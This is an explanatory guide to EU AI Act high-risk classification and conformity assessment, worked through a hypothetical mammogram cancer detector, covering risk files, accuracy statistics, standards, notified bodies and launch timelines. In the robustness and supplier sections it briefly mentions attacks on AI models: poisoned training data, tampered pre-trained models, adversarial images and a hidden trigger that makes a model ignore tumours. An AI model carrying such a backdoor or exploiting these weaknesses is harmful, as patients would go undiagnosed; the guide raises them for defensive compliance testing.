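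Emergency triage software can be high-risk by two routes. A tool that prioritises patients without making a clinical assessment falls under Annex III. The Commission's draft guidelines, quoted in RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, add that triage software may also be a medical device and then be high-risk under Article 6(1). If both routes apply, the Omnibus requires the provider to follow the medical device assessment, but it does not expressly settle whether the high-risk rules then start on 2 December 2027 (the Annex III date) or 2 August 2028 (the Annex I date). A cautious provider would prepare for the earlier date.

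A lane-keeping system is high-risk even if the carmaker describes it as a comfort feature, because unexpected steering could injure someone. The European Commission uses almost exactly this case to explain the failure test.

Articles 6(1a) and 6(1b) also matter for traffic-light software, because Annex III uses the term "safety component" for road traffic. A city could similarly say that its software only improves traffic flow, but the European Commission warns that a faulty control system could send crossing streams of traffic into each other or block ambulances. An analytics platform for the same traffic is not high-risk if it does not trigger changes to the signals.

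For the robot, the AI system's purpose determines whether it is high-risk. The Commission gives the example of a camera system that detects a person in the robot cell and stops or slows the machine to prevent injury. The Commission published its draft while machinery was still in Section A, so manufacturers reading it have to allow for the later move to Section B.

The weld-quality predictor is the hardest of the ten to classify. Article 6(1a) mentions only the non-safety aspects of quality control, so a predictor that finds cosmetic flaws in shelving is clearly excluded from the high-risk category. If the software is the last check on welds in a car chassis, a missed defect could eventually kill someone, and the wording of Article 6(1b) is broad enough to cover that. Even then, the predictor would probably not be high-risk. Inspection software that runs on the factory's computers is not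 a component of the car, and software that is part of the welding machine is high-risk only if the machine itself needs third-party assessment. The Act therefore leaves the danger of a bad weld largely to the safety rules for the finished car.

Shift allocation is much easier to classify. In the European Commission's example, a retail or logistics company ranks workers by punctuality, missed shifts, ratings and willingness to accept offered shifts. Those ranked lower may get fewer shifts and less variable pay. The system evaluates individual workers and affects their income, so it cannot use the exemption. The same reasoning applies to nurses, drivers and factory staff. Yusifli, a doctoral researcher who studied Article 6 and workplace AI, argues that high-risk status does not protect workers adequately. In Yusifli's view, the Act's approach comes from product safety and does not address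 the unequal power between employers and employees, so additional workplace rules are needed.

An app that identifies crop disease from a photograph only advises the farmer. If the app's model also controls a sprayer, it becomes part of a field machine, and the spray could harm someone nearby. The Commission says such a system may be a safety component even if its maker intended it only to reduce chemical use. Whether it is high-risk then depends on the assessment that machinery or tractor law requires.

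Military targeting software falls outside the EU AI Act only while its purpose is exclusively military, so a developer that adapts it for border police must classify that version from scratch.

### The state of the Commission's guidelines

The Commission was supposed to publish its guidelines on high-risk classification by 2 February 2026, six months before the first high-risk rules were then due to apply. It published a draft on 19 May. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the delay was an important reason the Omnibus moved so quickly, as more than 110 EU-based businesses and other groups lobbied for a two-year pause.

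The consultation was due to close on 23 June but was extended to 23 July, two weeks after the Omnibus was signed. In late October, the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk still described the guidelines as a draft. The compliance company Secure Privacy expects the final version by the end of 2026 (*EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*), but the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte says there is no formal timetable (*High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*).

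Even the final guidelines will not be binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. Authorities will probably still start from the Commission's reading, so a provider that departs from it needs a well-documented reason. The draft remains a good guide to safety functions because its explanation closely matches the one legislators added to the Act in July. It is less reliable on machinery and does not address the gap between Articles 3(14) and 6(1b) on damage to property.

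## Building the evidence that a high-risk system is safe

The provider of a high-risk system must show that the system meets Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act and that its own organisation meets Article 17. These articles also matter to machinery makers, because the AI requirements due in the Machinery Regulation are modelled on them.

This section uses a hypothetical cancer detector to show what building the safety evidence involves. The detector reads mammograms in a breast screening programme and flags those that may show cancer. The high-risk rules do not apply yet, so there is no record of failed assessments under them. The failures described here are instead familiar from machine-learning research and product testing.

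### Risk management

Article 9 requires a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider identifies known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It then removes or reduces them through design as far as is technically feasible, adds safeguards against those it cannot remove, and gives deployers information and, where needed, training. The remaining risk must be "judged acceptable". The Act sets no numerical threshold, so the provider has to choose its own criteria and justify them.

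The result is a risk file. For the detector, it would cover missed cancers, false alarms that lead to unnecessary biopsies, and radiologists who come to rely on the software too much. The file links each hazard to a safety measure, and each measure to a test showing that it works, so an assessor can trace any hazard to the evidence that it has been addressed. The test is often missing. For example, the file may list review by radiologists as the safeguard against the software's mistakes when nobody has tested whether radiologists catch them.

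Article 9 also requires testing against thresholds defined in advance. A provider that sets its threshold after seeing the results can nearly always find one that its system passes, so an assessor will want to know when the provider wrote its test plan. For example, the detector's maker might commit beforehand to showing, with 95% confidence, that the detector's sensitivity (the share of cancers it finds) is at least 90%.

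### Accuracy

The company tests the detector on mammograms from 400 women with cancer, and it flags 376 of them, a sensitivity of 94%. A different 400 women would give a slightly different result. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated so that it would contain the true value in about 95 of 100 such tests. The Wilson method, a common way to calculate the interval, gives a range of about 91% to 96% here. The lower bound is above 90%, so the detector passes. If the company had used mammograms from only 50 women with cancer and the detector had flagged 47, the sensitivity would still be 94%, but the lower bound would be about 84% and the detector would fail.

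Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout the system's life but doesn't give a number. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. Until those exist, the provider must justify its own metric, and a poor one can make a useless product look good. If 0.6% of the women screened have cancer, software that never flags anyone is right 99.4% of the time. The detector, which correctly clears 95% of healthy women (its specificity), is right only about 95% of the time. An assessor should look for separate figures for missed cancers and false alarms.

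The confidence interval covers only chance variation between samples of similar patients. It does not show how the detector would perform with another hospital's scanners. Testing on images from the hospitals that supplied the training data, or even on other images of the same patients, is a common mistake that tends to overstate how well the detector will perform elsewhere.

### Data

Under Article 10, the provider documents where its data came from, how it labelled them, what assumptions it made and what is missing. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also suit the place and setting where people will use the system.

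Suppose 40 of the 400 women with cancer belong to an ethnic minority and the detector found 36 of their cancers. That is 90%, with a lower bound of about 77% and an upper bound of about 96%. The test is too small to show whether the detector works as well for these women as for everyone else or misses almost a quarter of their cancers. Article 10 sets no minimum size for a subgroup, but it requires the provider to look for biases and identify gaps in its data, and the 77% lower bound is evidence of a gap.

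More data would narrow the range. If the detector found 180 of 200 cancers, the rate would still be 90%, but the lower bound would rise to about 85%. At a prevalence of 0.6%, the company would need screening records from about 33,000 women in this group to include 200 cancers, so it would probably collect known cases from hospital archives instead. It could also warn hospitals about the gap, but that would not improve the detector for those women.

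To run this analysis, the company needs to know the women's ethnic origin, which is specially protected personal data. The new Article 4a, which replaces a similar rule in Article 10, allows a provider to use such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would not do. The European Parliament and Council extended this permission to deployers, so a hospital can check the detector for bias among its own patients. The provider may not give other parties access to the data and must delete them once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends. An assessor may then be unable to repeat the calculation from the original records, so the provider should keep the analysis method and the aggregated results.

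Labels can also be wrong. If "no cancer" means only that a radiologist saw none, the data count every cancer the radiologist missed as healthy tissue, and a detector that finds one is recorded as raising a false alarm. A careful assessor checks whether the women labelled healthy were still healthy at a later examination.

### Instructions for use

Article 13 requires instructions that let deployers understand the system's output and use it properly. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, known limitations and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people.

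Among 100,000 women screened, about 600 have cancer. The detector flags 564 of them and misses 36. It also wrongly flags 4,970 of the 99,400 women without cancer, so about one in ten of its 5,534 alarms is correct.

If the company's test also included 400 women without cancer, the detector would wrongly flag about 20 of them, and 95% of its alarms would be right. The detector is equally good in screening, but only 0.6% of the women there have cancer, compared with half in the test. Instructions that reported only the test result would mislead the hospital about how many women it would have to call back. The instructions should give the expected share of correct alarms at the hospital's own prevalence and explain that this share changes with prevalence.

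A hospital that wants fewer false alarms would gain little from a more sensitive detector. Even if the detector found every cancer, only about 11% of its alarms would be correct. Halving the false alarms instead would raise the share to about 18%.

For the minority group, the instructions should state that the system found 36 of 40 cancers and give the interval, because "90%" alone suggests more certainty than the test supports. An assessor can check each figure in the instructions against the test report, and should do the same for sales material, where companies tend to put their most flattering number.

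### Human oversight and logging

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its output and stop it. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

The detector makes oversight difficult in two ways. Nine out of ten alarms are false, so radiologists may begin to dismiss them too quickly. Only about one in 2,600 of the women it does not flag has cancer, and few people stay alert for something so rare. The company could test oversight by giving radiologists a realistic workload that includes some of the detector's errors and counting how many they catch. An instruction that "a qualified doctor must review all results" is much weaker evidence, though it is far easier to produce.

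Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically. A useful log for the detector would contain an image identifier, the time, the software version, the alarm threshold and the output. An assessor can pick an old case and ask the company to reconstruct it, which the company cannot do if the software version is missing from the log.

Providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for breast screening, where a missed cancer may not be found until the next screening, often two years later. A provider that deletes its logs after six months could lose the evidence it needs to investigate.

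### Robustness and cybersecurity

Article 15 also requires resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The compliance checklist *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists test reports on how the system behaves under difficult or imperfect conditions. The detector's maker could test it on blurred images, images from several manufacturers' scanners and images taken after a scanner update.

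The cybersecurity requirement in Article 15 covers attacks specific to AI. An attacker might poison the training data, tamper with a pre-trained model that the provider uses, alter an image slightly so that a detector misses a tumour, or extract confidential information from the model. A provider that thoroughly tests its servers and network but never attacks the model itself has not shown that it meets this part of the requirement.

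Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both accidents and deliberate attacks, while Article 15 treats attacks as a matter of cybersecurity. An assessor should therefore check whether a "robustness test" covered accidents, attacks or both. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) tries to reconcile the legal and research terms.

### When the Cyber Resilience Act is enough

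The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security requirements for products with digital elements. Its Article 12, which Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 - 12)* reprints, treats a high-risk AI system as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements under three conditions:

- The product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements.
- The manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet that Act's requirements.
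- The declaration of conformity under that Act demonstrates the level of cybersecurity that Article 15 requires.

The Omnibus repeated this rule in Article 42(3) of the AI Act. The third condition prevents the rule from becoming a loophole, because a declaration that covers passwords and software updates but not poisoned training data does not demonstrate everything Article 15 requires. The rule does not cover accuracy or robustness, so the provider must prove those separately.

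The cancer detector cannot benefit from the rule, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, as well as type-approved cars and certified aircraft. A company that sells traffic-light control software could use the rule, but the Cyber Resilience Act's main obligations begin on 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's rules for Annex III systems. The first standard supporting the Cyber Resilience Act appeared on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, so manufacturers have only just begun to get technical guidance.

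### Documentation and quality management

Article 11 requires technical documentation that lets an authority or notified body judge whether the system complies. The documentation describes the system's design, data, tests, oversight measures and known limits, and includes test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. Errors are most likely when a company writes the documentation from memory at the end of development, or updates the model without updating the documentation. An assessor can start by checking that the documentation and test reports cover the same version of the system that is on sale.

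Small and medium-sized companies, and now also somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may use a simplified form that the Commission must create. Notified bodies must accept the form, but the shorter description does not reduce the testing a company needs to do.

Article 17 requires the provider to have written procedures for design, testing, data management, risk management, changes to the system and monitoring after sale, and to make clear who is responsible for each. For the detector, an assessor might ask who can approve a retrained model and what happened the last time someone wanted to release one that had failed a test. Records of actual decisions are better evidence than written procedures, because a company can easily buy procedures that its engineers never follow. A medical device maker can add the AI procedures to its existing quality system.

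### Building on someone else's model

Many providers build on a general-purpose model that another company trained. The provider remains responsible for the whole system, although the model's supplier holds much of the evidence.

Two articles of the AI Act help providers of high-risk systems get information from their suppliers. Article 53 requires suppliers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them basic documentation about the model's capabilities and limitations. Suppliers of free and open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model poses systemic risk. Article 25(4) goes further for high-risk systems by requiring the provider and the supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply fully. The Omnibus explicitly added AI models to what this agreement must cover. Open-source suppliers of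 tools and components are exempt from Article 25(4), but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if they publish their models under an open licence.

A supplier cannot avoid Article 25(4) by stating that its system is not for high-risk use. That exception is in Article 25(2), which covers systems that others turn into high-risk ones. However, the Act protects trade secrets, and a small medical software company has little power to negotiate with a large AI developer. If the supplier refuses to cooperate, the safest course may be to use another model. A company that downloads an open model may have nobody to negotiate with.

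The duty to make a written agreement applies to the detector from 2 August 2028, when the high-risk rules start to cover it. A company that chooses its model earlier should negotiate the terms when it makes that choice. It needs a fixed version of the model, notice before any change, a description of the training data, a list of known failure modes and permission to run security tests.

Suppose the cancer detector uses a model on the supplier's servers, so the company that makes the detector can send images and see the answers but cannot inspect the model. The company can still measure sensitivity and specificity, and the figure of 376 out of 400 means as much as it would for any other detector, unless the test images were in the model's training data. In that case, the result may overstate the detector's performance. The company cannot rule this out without information from the supplier,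 but it can reduce the risk by testing on images taken after the model's training ended.

Other things are harder to show from outside. Someone may have tampered with the model so that it ignores tumours whenever an image contains a particular mark, and ordinary test images would not reveal this. The strongest attacks on a model rely on access to its internal workings, so passing a test without that access is weaker evidence of security. The company also cannot document the origin of data it has never seen. It is unclear how far Article 10 applies to the data used to train a general-purpose model, and no company could check billions of images and texts for errors the way it checks its own mammograms.

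If the company downloads an open model, it can keep the version fixed and use the model's internal workings to attack it, but it may still know little about the training data. Even with full access, it could not prove that the model contains no hidden trigger.

### The standards in late 2026

JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, is writing the harmonised standards for these articles. Only the quality management standard, EN 18286, is finished and has legal effect for high-risk systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

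The table combines these dates with the July overview in Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), a later list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, and the cybersecurity schedule in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* ("prEN" marks a draft).

| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published; cited in the Official Journal |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft; consultation ran until 30 July 2026 |
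| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft; consultation ran until 30 July 2026; publication planned for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft; consultation ran until 20 August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 and 18229-3 | Transparency and human oversight | In development |
| prEN 18281 | Measuring the accuracy of computer vision | Draft; consultation finished by July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 and 18284 | Bias; data quality | Drafts; in July, consultation was expected in September 2026 |

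The quality management standard EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity with requirements on the provider's organisation. A well-organised company can still make a detector that misses too many cancers, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says the standard "changes everything". The standards most relevant to the detector's performance, on computer vision, data and bias, are still drafts.

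The remaining dates are uncertain. A paper published by the Council of the EU gave August 2026 as the revised deadline for the standards, and most missed it. The cybersecurity draft went out for consultation more than eight months late, so publication in January looks optimistic. After a standard is published, the Commission has to check it against the Act before citing it, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with both the AI Act and their sector's law, but those will build on the AI standards and so will probably take longer.

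CEN and CENELEC introduced a faster procedure for developing standards in October 2025. If national members approve a draft during consultation, it can skip the final vote. Comments from the consultation are then left for the standard's next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Providers would get standards sooner, but the first versions could contain problems that reviewers had already pointed out.

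### What standards can settle about acceptable risk

A standard can specify how the detector's maker should calculate sensitivity, how to report uncertainty and what to record when it accepts a risk. Deciding whether 36 missed cancers per 100,000 women is acceptable is much harder. The answer depends partly on how many cancers radiologists would miss without the detector, which is a question of fact. It also depends on how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one more cancer, which technical expertise alone cannot settle. JTC 21's members make this judgement for the public if they set a limit; otherwise each provider makes its own.

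The committee's membership is therefore important, and critics complained about it to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. According to the Ombudsman, they had first written to the Commission about JTC 21's transparency and the range of expertise among its members. The Commission replied that it could not share the committee's minutes widely with the public because of data protection and copyright. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness in how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

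Publishing the minutes would show who argued for which limits, but the judgement would still be just as political. The European Ombudsman also asked whether the Commission would replace deficient standards with "common specifications", technical rules that the Commission adopts itself and that give the same presumption of conformity. This would make a public institution responsible for any limits on risk, though the Commission would still need technical experts to help write them.

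## Getting a system assessed and onto the market

Once the evidence is complete, the provider puts the system through a conformity assessment. Providers of most Annex III systems do this themselves, but the maker of the cancer detector needs a notified body.

### The route for a Section A product

The Omnibus rewrote Article 43(3), which sets the procedure for products under Section A laws. For the cancer detector, it works as follows.

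1. The company applies to a notified body under medical device law, as it would for software without AI. The body examines the technical file, including the clinical evidence.
2. In the same assessment, the body checks the AI requirements in Articles 8 to 15. It can inspect the training and test data, ask for more tests, and run its own if the company's tests do not convince it.
3. The body audits the company's quality management against Article 17 of the AI Act as well as medical device law.
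4. After receiving its certificates, the company signs a single declaration of conformity for all the EU laws that require one. It must keep the declaration for ten years after the detector goes on the market.
5. The company adds the CE mark, followed by the notified body's number. For software, the mark can be digital.

Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VII*, the notified body can also demand access to the trained model and its parameters, but only after other reasonable ways of checking compliance have failed. If the detector runs on another company's model, the detector's maker may not have that access, so its contract with the model's supplier should cover access for the notified body too.

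If the training data do not meet the Act's requirements, the company must retrain the detector before it can apply again, so discovering a data problem late is expensive. Notified bodies for medical devices hold "structured dialogues" with manufacturers before an application, where a company can find out what evidence the body expects. The body cannot advise on how to fix the data, because Article 31 bars it from consultancy.

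### Self-assessment for most Annex III systems

Providers of the systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include traffic control, recruitment and emergency triage, follow a procedure called internal control. A company that sells traffic-light software checks for itself that its quality management and technical documentation comply with the Act, and that its development process and post-sale monitoring plan match the documentation. Nobody outside the company has to see this documentation before the software goes on sale, even though a fault could cause a crash. The company then signs the declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the system at national level. Providers of most other Annex III systems register in the EU database instead.

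Biometric systems, in point 1, follow stricter rules. Their providers may use internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications, as the amended text from Osborne Clarke shows. While neither exists, providers need a notified body from 2 December 2027. When a company builds a biometric system on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office is usually responsible for the assessment, but it must give the work to a notified body, which the provider pays for.

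### When a high-risk product can avoid a notified body

By default, some product laws require a notified body to assess the product, but they waive this requirement for manufacturers that follow harmonised standards. The default requirement is enough to make the AI high-risk under Article 6(1), but recital 20 of the Omnibus confirms that the manufacturer can still use the waiver.

Suppose a ride-on toy car uses AI to brake before obstacles. Under EU toy law, its maker can assess the toy itself if it applies harmonised standards covering all the safety requirements; otherwise a notified body must examine the toy. For self-assessment, the AI Act also requires the maker to apply harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements in Articles 8 to 15.

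The choice depends on standards because they partly replace the outside examiner. They define compliance in advance, so the maker has less room to set convenient criteria for itself. If the toy maker followed only toy standards, nobody outside the company would have helped decide how safe the AI needed to be.

The toy maker cannot meet this condition yet, because the only AI standard that the Commission has cited for high-risk systems covers quality management (Article 17). It is safer to assume that the toy needs a notified body until the other standards exist. Article 43(3) also says that manufacturers do not have to use a notified body "only because" a product contains high-risk AI, but reading this as permission to self-assess without AI standards would make the condition about those standards pointless.

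None of this helps the maker of the cancer detector, because medical device law requires a notified body to assess the detector regardless of which standards the company follows.

### Which notified bodies may assess AI

Normally, a notified body needs a designation under the AI Act to assess high-risk AI. For now, Article 43(3) also lets bodies notified under a Section A law assess the AI in that law's products. Their existing notification must show that an authority checked them against four paragraphs of Article 31. Those paragraphs cover independence from providers, a ban on developing or advising on the systems they assess, professional competence, and permanent staff who know AI, data and the Act's requirements.

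The staffing condition could exclude many notified bodies, because an authority that assessed a body in 2020 cannot have checked its knowledge of requirements that became law in 2024. A provider should ask its notified body which document shows that the body meets the condition.

The original Act gave existing bodies this power, but the Omnibus requires them to apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The designation procedure checks whether they meet all of Article 31, including the rules on cybersecurity, confidentiality and liability insurance, and determines which kinds of AI they may assess.

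It is unclear whether a body that applies on time can keep using its temporary power if it is still waiting for a decision after that date. Recital 18 describes the power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, but Article 43(3) sets only the deadline for applying. If the recital's limit applies, the body would have to stop about six months before the high-risk rules for products start on 2 August 2028. The article supports letting the body continue, and a recital cannot override an article. Even so, a provider planning a 2028 launch should ask the body how it will handle an unfinished assessment.

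The temporary power does not cover the biometric systems in Annex III. Their providers depend entirely on bodies with a new designation, and they need those bodies eight months earlier than medical device makers do.

The Omnibus also tries to make designation faster. A body can submit a single application and go through one assessment under both the AI Act and a sector law, but only if the sector law allows this. A body designated under several Section A laws applies only once under the AI Act and can reuse documents from its earlier designations. After a member state notifies a new body, the Commission and the other member states have two weeks to object if the body has an accreditation certificate, or two months if it relies on other evidence.

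### The codes that define a body's competence

The new Annex XIV lists codes for the products and technologies that a body may assess. To assess a system, a body needs both the product code and the technology code that cover it. The table shows which codes apply in a few examples.

| System | Product or use code | Technology code |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer detector trained on mammograms | AIP 0111, medical devices | AIH 0204, image and video |
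| Cancer detector built on a general-purpose model | AIP 0111, medical devices | AIH 0301, generative AI and systems based on general-purpose models |
| Face recognition at a distance | AIB 0201, remote biometric identification | AIH 0204, image and video |
| Medical AI agent that plans and carries out several steps | AIP 0111, medical devices | AIH 0401, emerging technologies, including agentic AI |

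The code for agentic AI, AIH 0401, is hard to apply. It covers emerging technologies "not covered by other codes", but most current agents run on general-purpose models, which already have their own code, AIH 0301. The legislators named agentic AI explicitly, so they probably meant AIH 0401 to cover some agents. The provider of a medical agent would do best to look for a body with both codes.

The code also combines agents with technologies that do not exist yet, so a body that holds it may not have experience with agents. A provider could ask how the body would test a system that chooses its own sequence of actions, since checking individual outputs would miss errors that build up over several steps. The Commission can revise the list through delegated acts.

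### Capacity, waiting times and fees

It is unclear whether any member state has designated a notified body under the AI Act yet. Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, expected designation procedures to begin only in early 2027, because the EU and member states first had to adopt implementing rules. It warned that this would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and assess the devices, and predicted bottlenecks towards the end of that period.

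Team-NB's members would bear the cost of designation, so they have an interest in a lighter procedure. Taylor reported in *Euro Roundup* (2025) that they wanted to rely on existing frameworks, arguing that they already certify AI devices under official supervision. They also asked officials to consider compensating them for rising costs. They do have experience with medical AI, but medical device law did not require them to check everything in the AI Act.

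Some notified bodies may not seek designation. According to RAPS's *Euro Convergence*, a panel moderator from the medical technology company Philips said in 2025 that only 20 of Team-NB's 44 members were interested. That figure may be out of date, because the Omnibus has since set existing bodies a deadline to apply. A device maker whose notified body does not apply would have to find another, probably one that is already busy.

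The medical device sector gives some idea of the workload. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) counted 52 notified bodies for medical devices other than laboratory tests at the end of 2025. They had received 31,101 applications under the current regulation and issued 11,359 quality system certificates and 5,802 product certificates. The applications include requests to change existing certificates and some that manufacturers withdrew, so the difference between applications and certificates is not a backlog.

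The same survey found that 48 of the 52 notified bodies were accepting new clients, so manufacturers can still find one for ordinary medical work. The survey also showed that manufacturers cause some of the delays. Forty-eight bodies had clients who asked to submit their technical documentation late, and 20 of those bodies said this affected more than half of the files.

Manufacturers will soon have firmer limits on waiting times. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026) gives notified bodies for medical devices the following maximum times:

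- 30 days to review a complete application and sign the contract
- 120 days to audit the quality management system
- 90 days to assess the product, normally in parallel with the audit
- 20 days to decide and issue the certificates

The time limit totals 170 days when the audit and product assessment run in parallel. The wait can be much longer because the notified body may pause the time limit up to four times during each while the manufacturer answers questions. The AI requirements are part of the medical device assessment, so the limits should cover them too. The limits apply from 25 February 2027, but not to initial assessments under contracts signed before then, according to Arnold & Porter's *EU Implements New Rules On Uniform Procedural Requirements For Notified Body Assessments* (2026).

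There is no standard fee for the AI part of an assessment. A specialist at the notified body BSI told the 2025 panel that costs would rise because bodies had to compete with other companies for AI experts. Under the new regulation, a notified body for medical devices must give an itemised estimate and warn the manufacturer before the cost rises by more than 10%. From 2028, notified bodies must also report their actual times and costs each year. Those reports will be the first good basis for comparing bodies, but they will come too late for a company choosing one in 2027.

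### Where sector rules may replace AI Act duties

The Commission is due to adopt delegated acts on equivalent sector rules by 2 August 2027, and these may make some of the assessment unnecessary. Its power under Article 2(13) covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so the Commission can reduce a provider's duties but not those a hospital has as a deployer under Article 26.

For medical devices, risk management and quality management seem the most likely candidates, because medical device law already has detailed rules on both. The AI Act's requirements on bias and training data have less obvious equivalents there. A provider cannot make this judgement for itself, so it should prepare for the full requirements until the Commission acts.

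The exemptions may also take effect after the deadline for adopting them, because the European Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act and can extend that period by another three. If the Commission adopted the act on the last permitted day, it might not enter into force until February 2028.

The Commission is due to issue guidelines by 1 August 2027 on combining AI Act duties with those under Section A laws. They will explain how to use existing provisions that let a company keep one set of documentation, one risk management process and one quality system. The guidelines could save the detector's maker from writing the same document twice, but they cannot remove any requirement.

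### Testing before sale

In a regulatory sandbox, the provider follows a test plan agreed with the authority. At the end, the authority writes a report, which notified bodies must "take positively into account" under the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). This can speed up the assessment. The provider remains liable for any damage it causes during the tests, but authorities may not fine it under the AI Act if it follows the plan and their guidance in good faith.

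Article 60 allows testing in real conditions outside a sandbox. It originally covered Annex III systems, and the Omnibus extended it to Section A products. Vehicles and other Section B products have a separate rule, Article 60a, under which each member state decides whether to allow testing.

Under Article 60, the provider submits a test plan to the market surveillance authority. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law requires express permission. The test can last up to six months and can be extended once for up to six more. Participants must normally give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. The provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's outputs. Rules for the product's sector, such as those on clinical investigations of medical devices, still apply.

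If radiologists in a trial relied on the detector and missed a cancer, nobody could undo the delay in treatment. The company can avoid this by running the detector while the radiologists read every image as usual, without seeing its results. This would show how well the detector works with the hospital's scanners and how many alarms it raises, but not how radiologists react to them.

A six-month trial is also a poor way to measure the detector's sensitivity. At a prevalence of 0.6%, it would need about 67,000 women to include 400 with cancer, and some of those cancers would be found only at the next screening. Archived images with known outcomes are better for that purpose.

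### Changes that require a new assessment

Under *Article 43* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, even if the provider modifies only a system that a customer already uses. Changes planned for in the initial assessment do not count as substantial, so a provider can avoid many repeat assessments by describing future changes in its first application. The detector's maker might plan to retrain the model every three months on images from the same types of scanner, and release a new version only if it passes the original sensitivity and specificity tests. A notified body that accepts this plan has assessed the limits within which the detector may change.

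A vague plan offers much less protection, because an assessor cannot tell from "We will improve the model regularly" whether a later version stays within the plan. A new use, such as diagnosing women who already have symptoms, would change the detector's purpose and require a new assessment. Lowering the alarm threshold might also require one if the plan did not cover it, because the detector would find more cancers but raise more false alarms.

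Medical device law has its own approval procedure for changes to a certified device. Under the new time limits, a notified body can take up to 30 days to review a planned change, 90 to carry out any further assessment and 20 to update the certificate. The total can reach 140 days, which is longer than the three months between versions, so a company that needed full approval for every retrained model could fall permanently behind.

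A hospital that retrains the detector on its own patients' data becomes the provider of the modified system if the maker did not plan for the change and it affects compliance. The hospital must then get a new assessment for that version.

### A work plan for a launch in December 2028

Suppose the company wants to sell the cancer detector from 1 December 2028 and submits a complete application on 1 November 2027. Without interruptions, the maximum assessment times would run until about 19 April 2028. That leaves more than seven months for questions, corrections and a possible queue at the notified body.

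The company could instead try to sell its first unit before 2 August 2028 and use the exemption for older systems. Other companies may try the same, which would add to the rush at notified bodies that summer. The exemption would also be unreliable for a detector that its maker retrains every three months.

| Date | What the company does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Confirms the classification and asks several notified bodies about their AI staff, codes and designation plans | Its current notified body may not seek designation |
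| February 2027 | Agrees on access and support with the model's supplier, and sets its test thresholds | It needs both before testing starts |
| March 2027 | Submits the plan for a real-world test | The authority may take 30 days, or longer if national law requires express approval |
| April to September 2027 | Runs the detector in the background at partner hospitals and tests it on archive images | The trial shows how it works in practice, and the archive images measure its sensitivity |
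| August 2027 | Checks the Commission's guidelines and any delegated act under Article 2(13) | Some duties may overlap with medical device law or become narrower |
| October 2027 | Fixes the version for assessment and completes the technical file, including planned changes | The tests and documentation must describe the same version |
| 1 November 2027 | Submits the application | This leaves time for clock-stops |
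| 28 January 2028 | Gets written confirmation that the notified body has applied for designation or already has it | The temporary power may end around this date |
| February to September 2028 | Answers questions, corrects faults and repeats tests where necessary | The notified body may ask for more evidence |
| 2 August 2028 | Checks that the notified body can still complete the assessment | The high-risk rules for products begin |
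| October 2028 | Receives the certificates, signs the declaration and adds the CE mark | The company needs all of these before the launch |
| 1 December 2028 | Starts selling the detector and monitoring its performance | The provider's duties continue after sale |

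## AI in medicine

The cancer detector is high-risk because medical device law requires a notified body to assess it. Whether other medical AI needs a notified body depends on its class under one of two regulations. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), Regulation (EU) 2017/745, covers products for diagnosing, monitoring or treating patients, including software that detects tumours in scans such as mammograms. The In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR), Regulation (EU) 2017/746, covers tests on samples taken from the body, including software that detects cancer cells in biopsy images.

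### How device law classes software

The MDR has four classes. The European Commission describes class I as low risk, class IIa as low to medium, class IIb as medium to high and class III as high. Manufacturers certify most class I devices themselves, but they need a notified body for the other classes. For software, Rule 11 in the regulation's Annex VIII sets the class:

- Software that provides information used for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa.
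- It is in class IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention.
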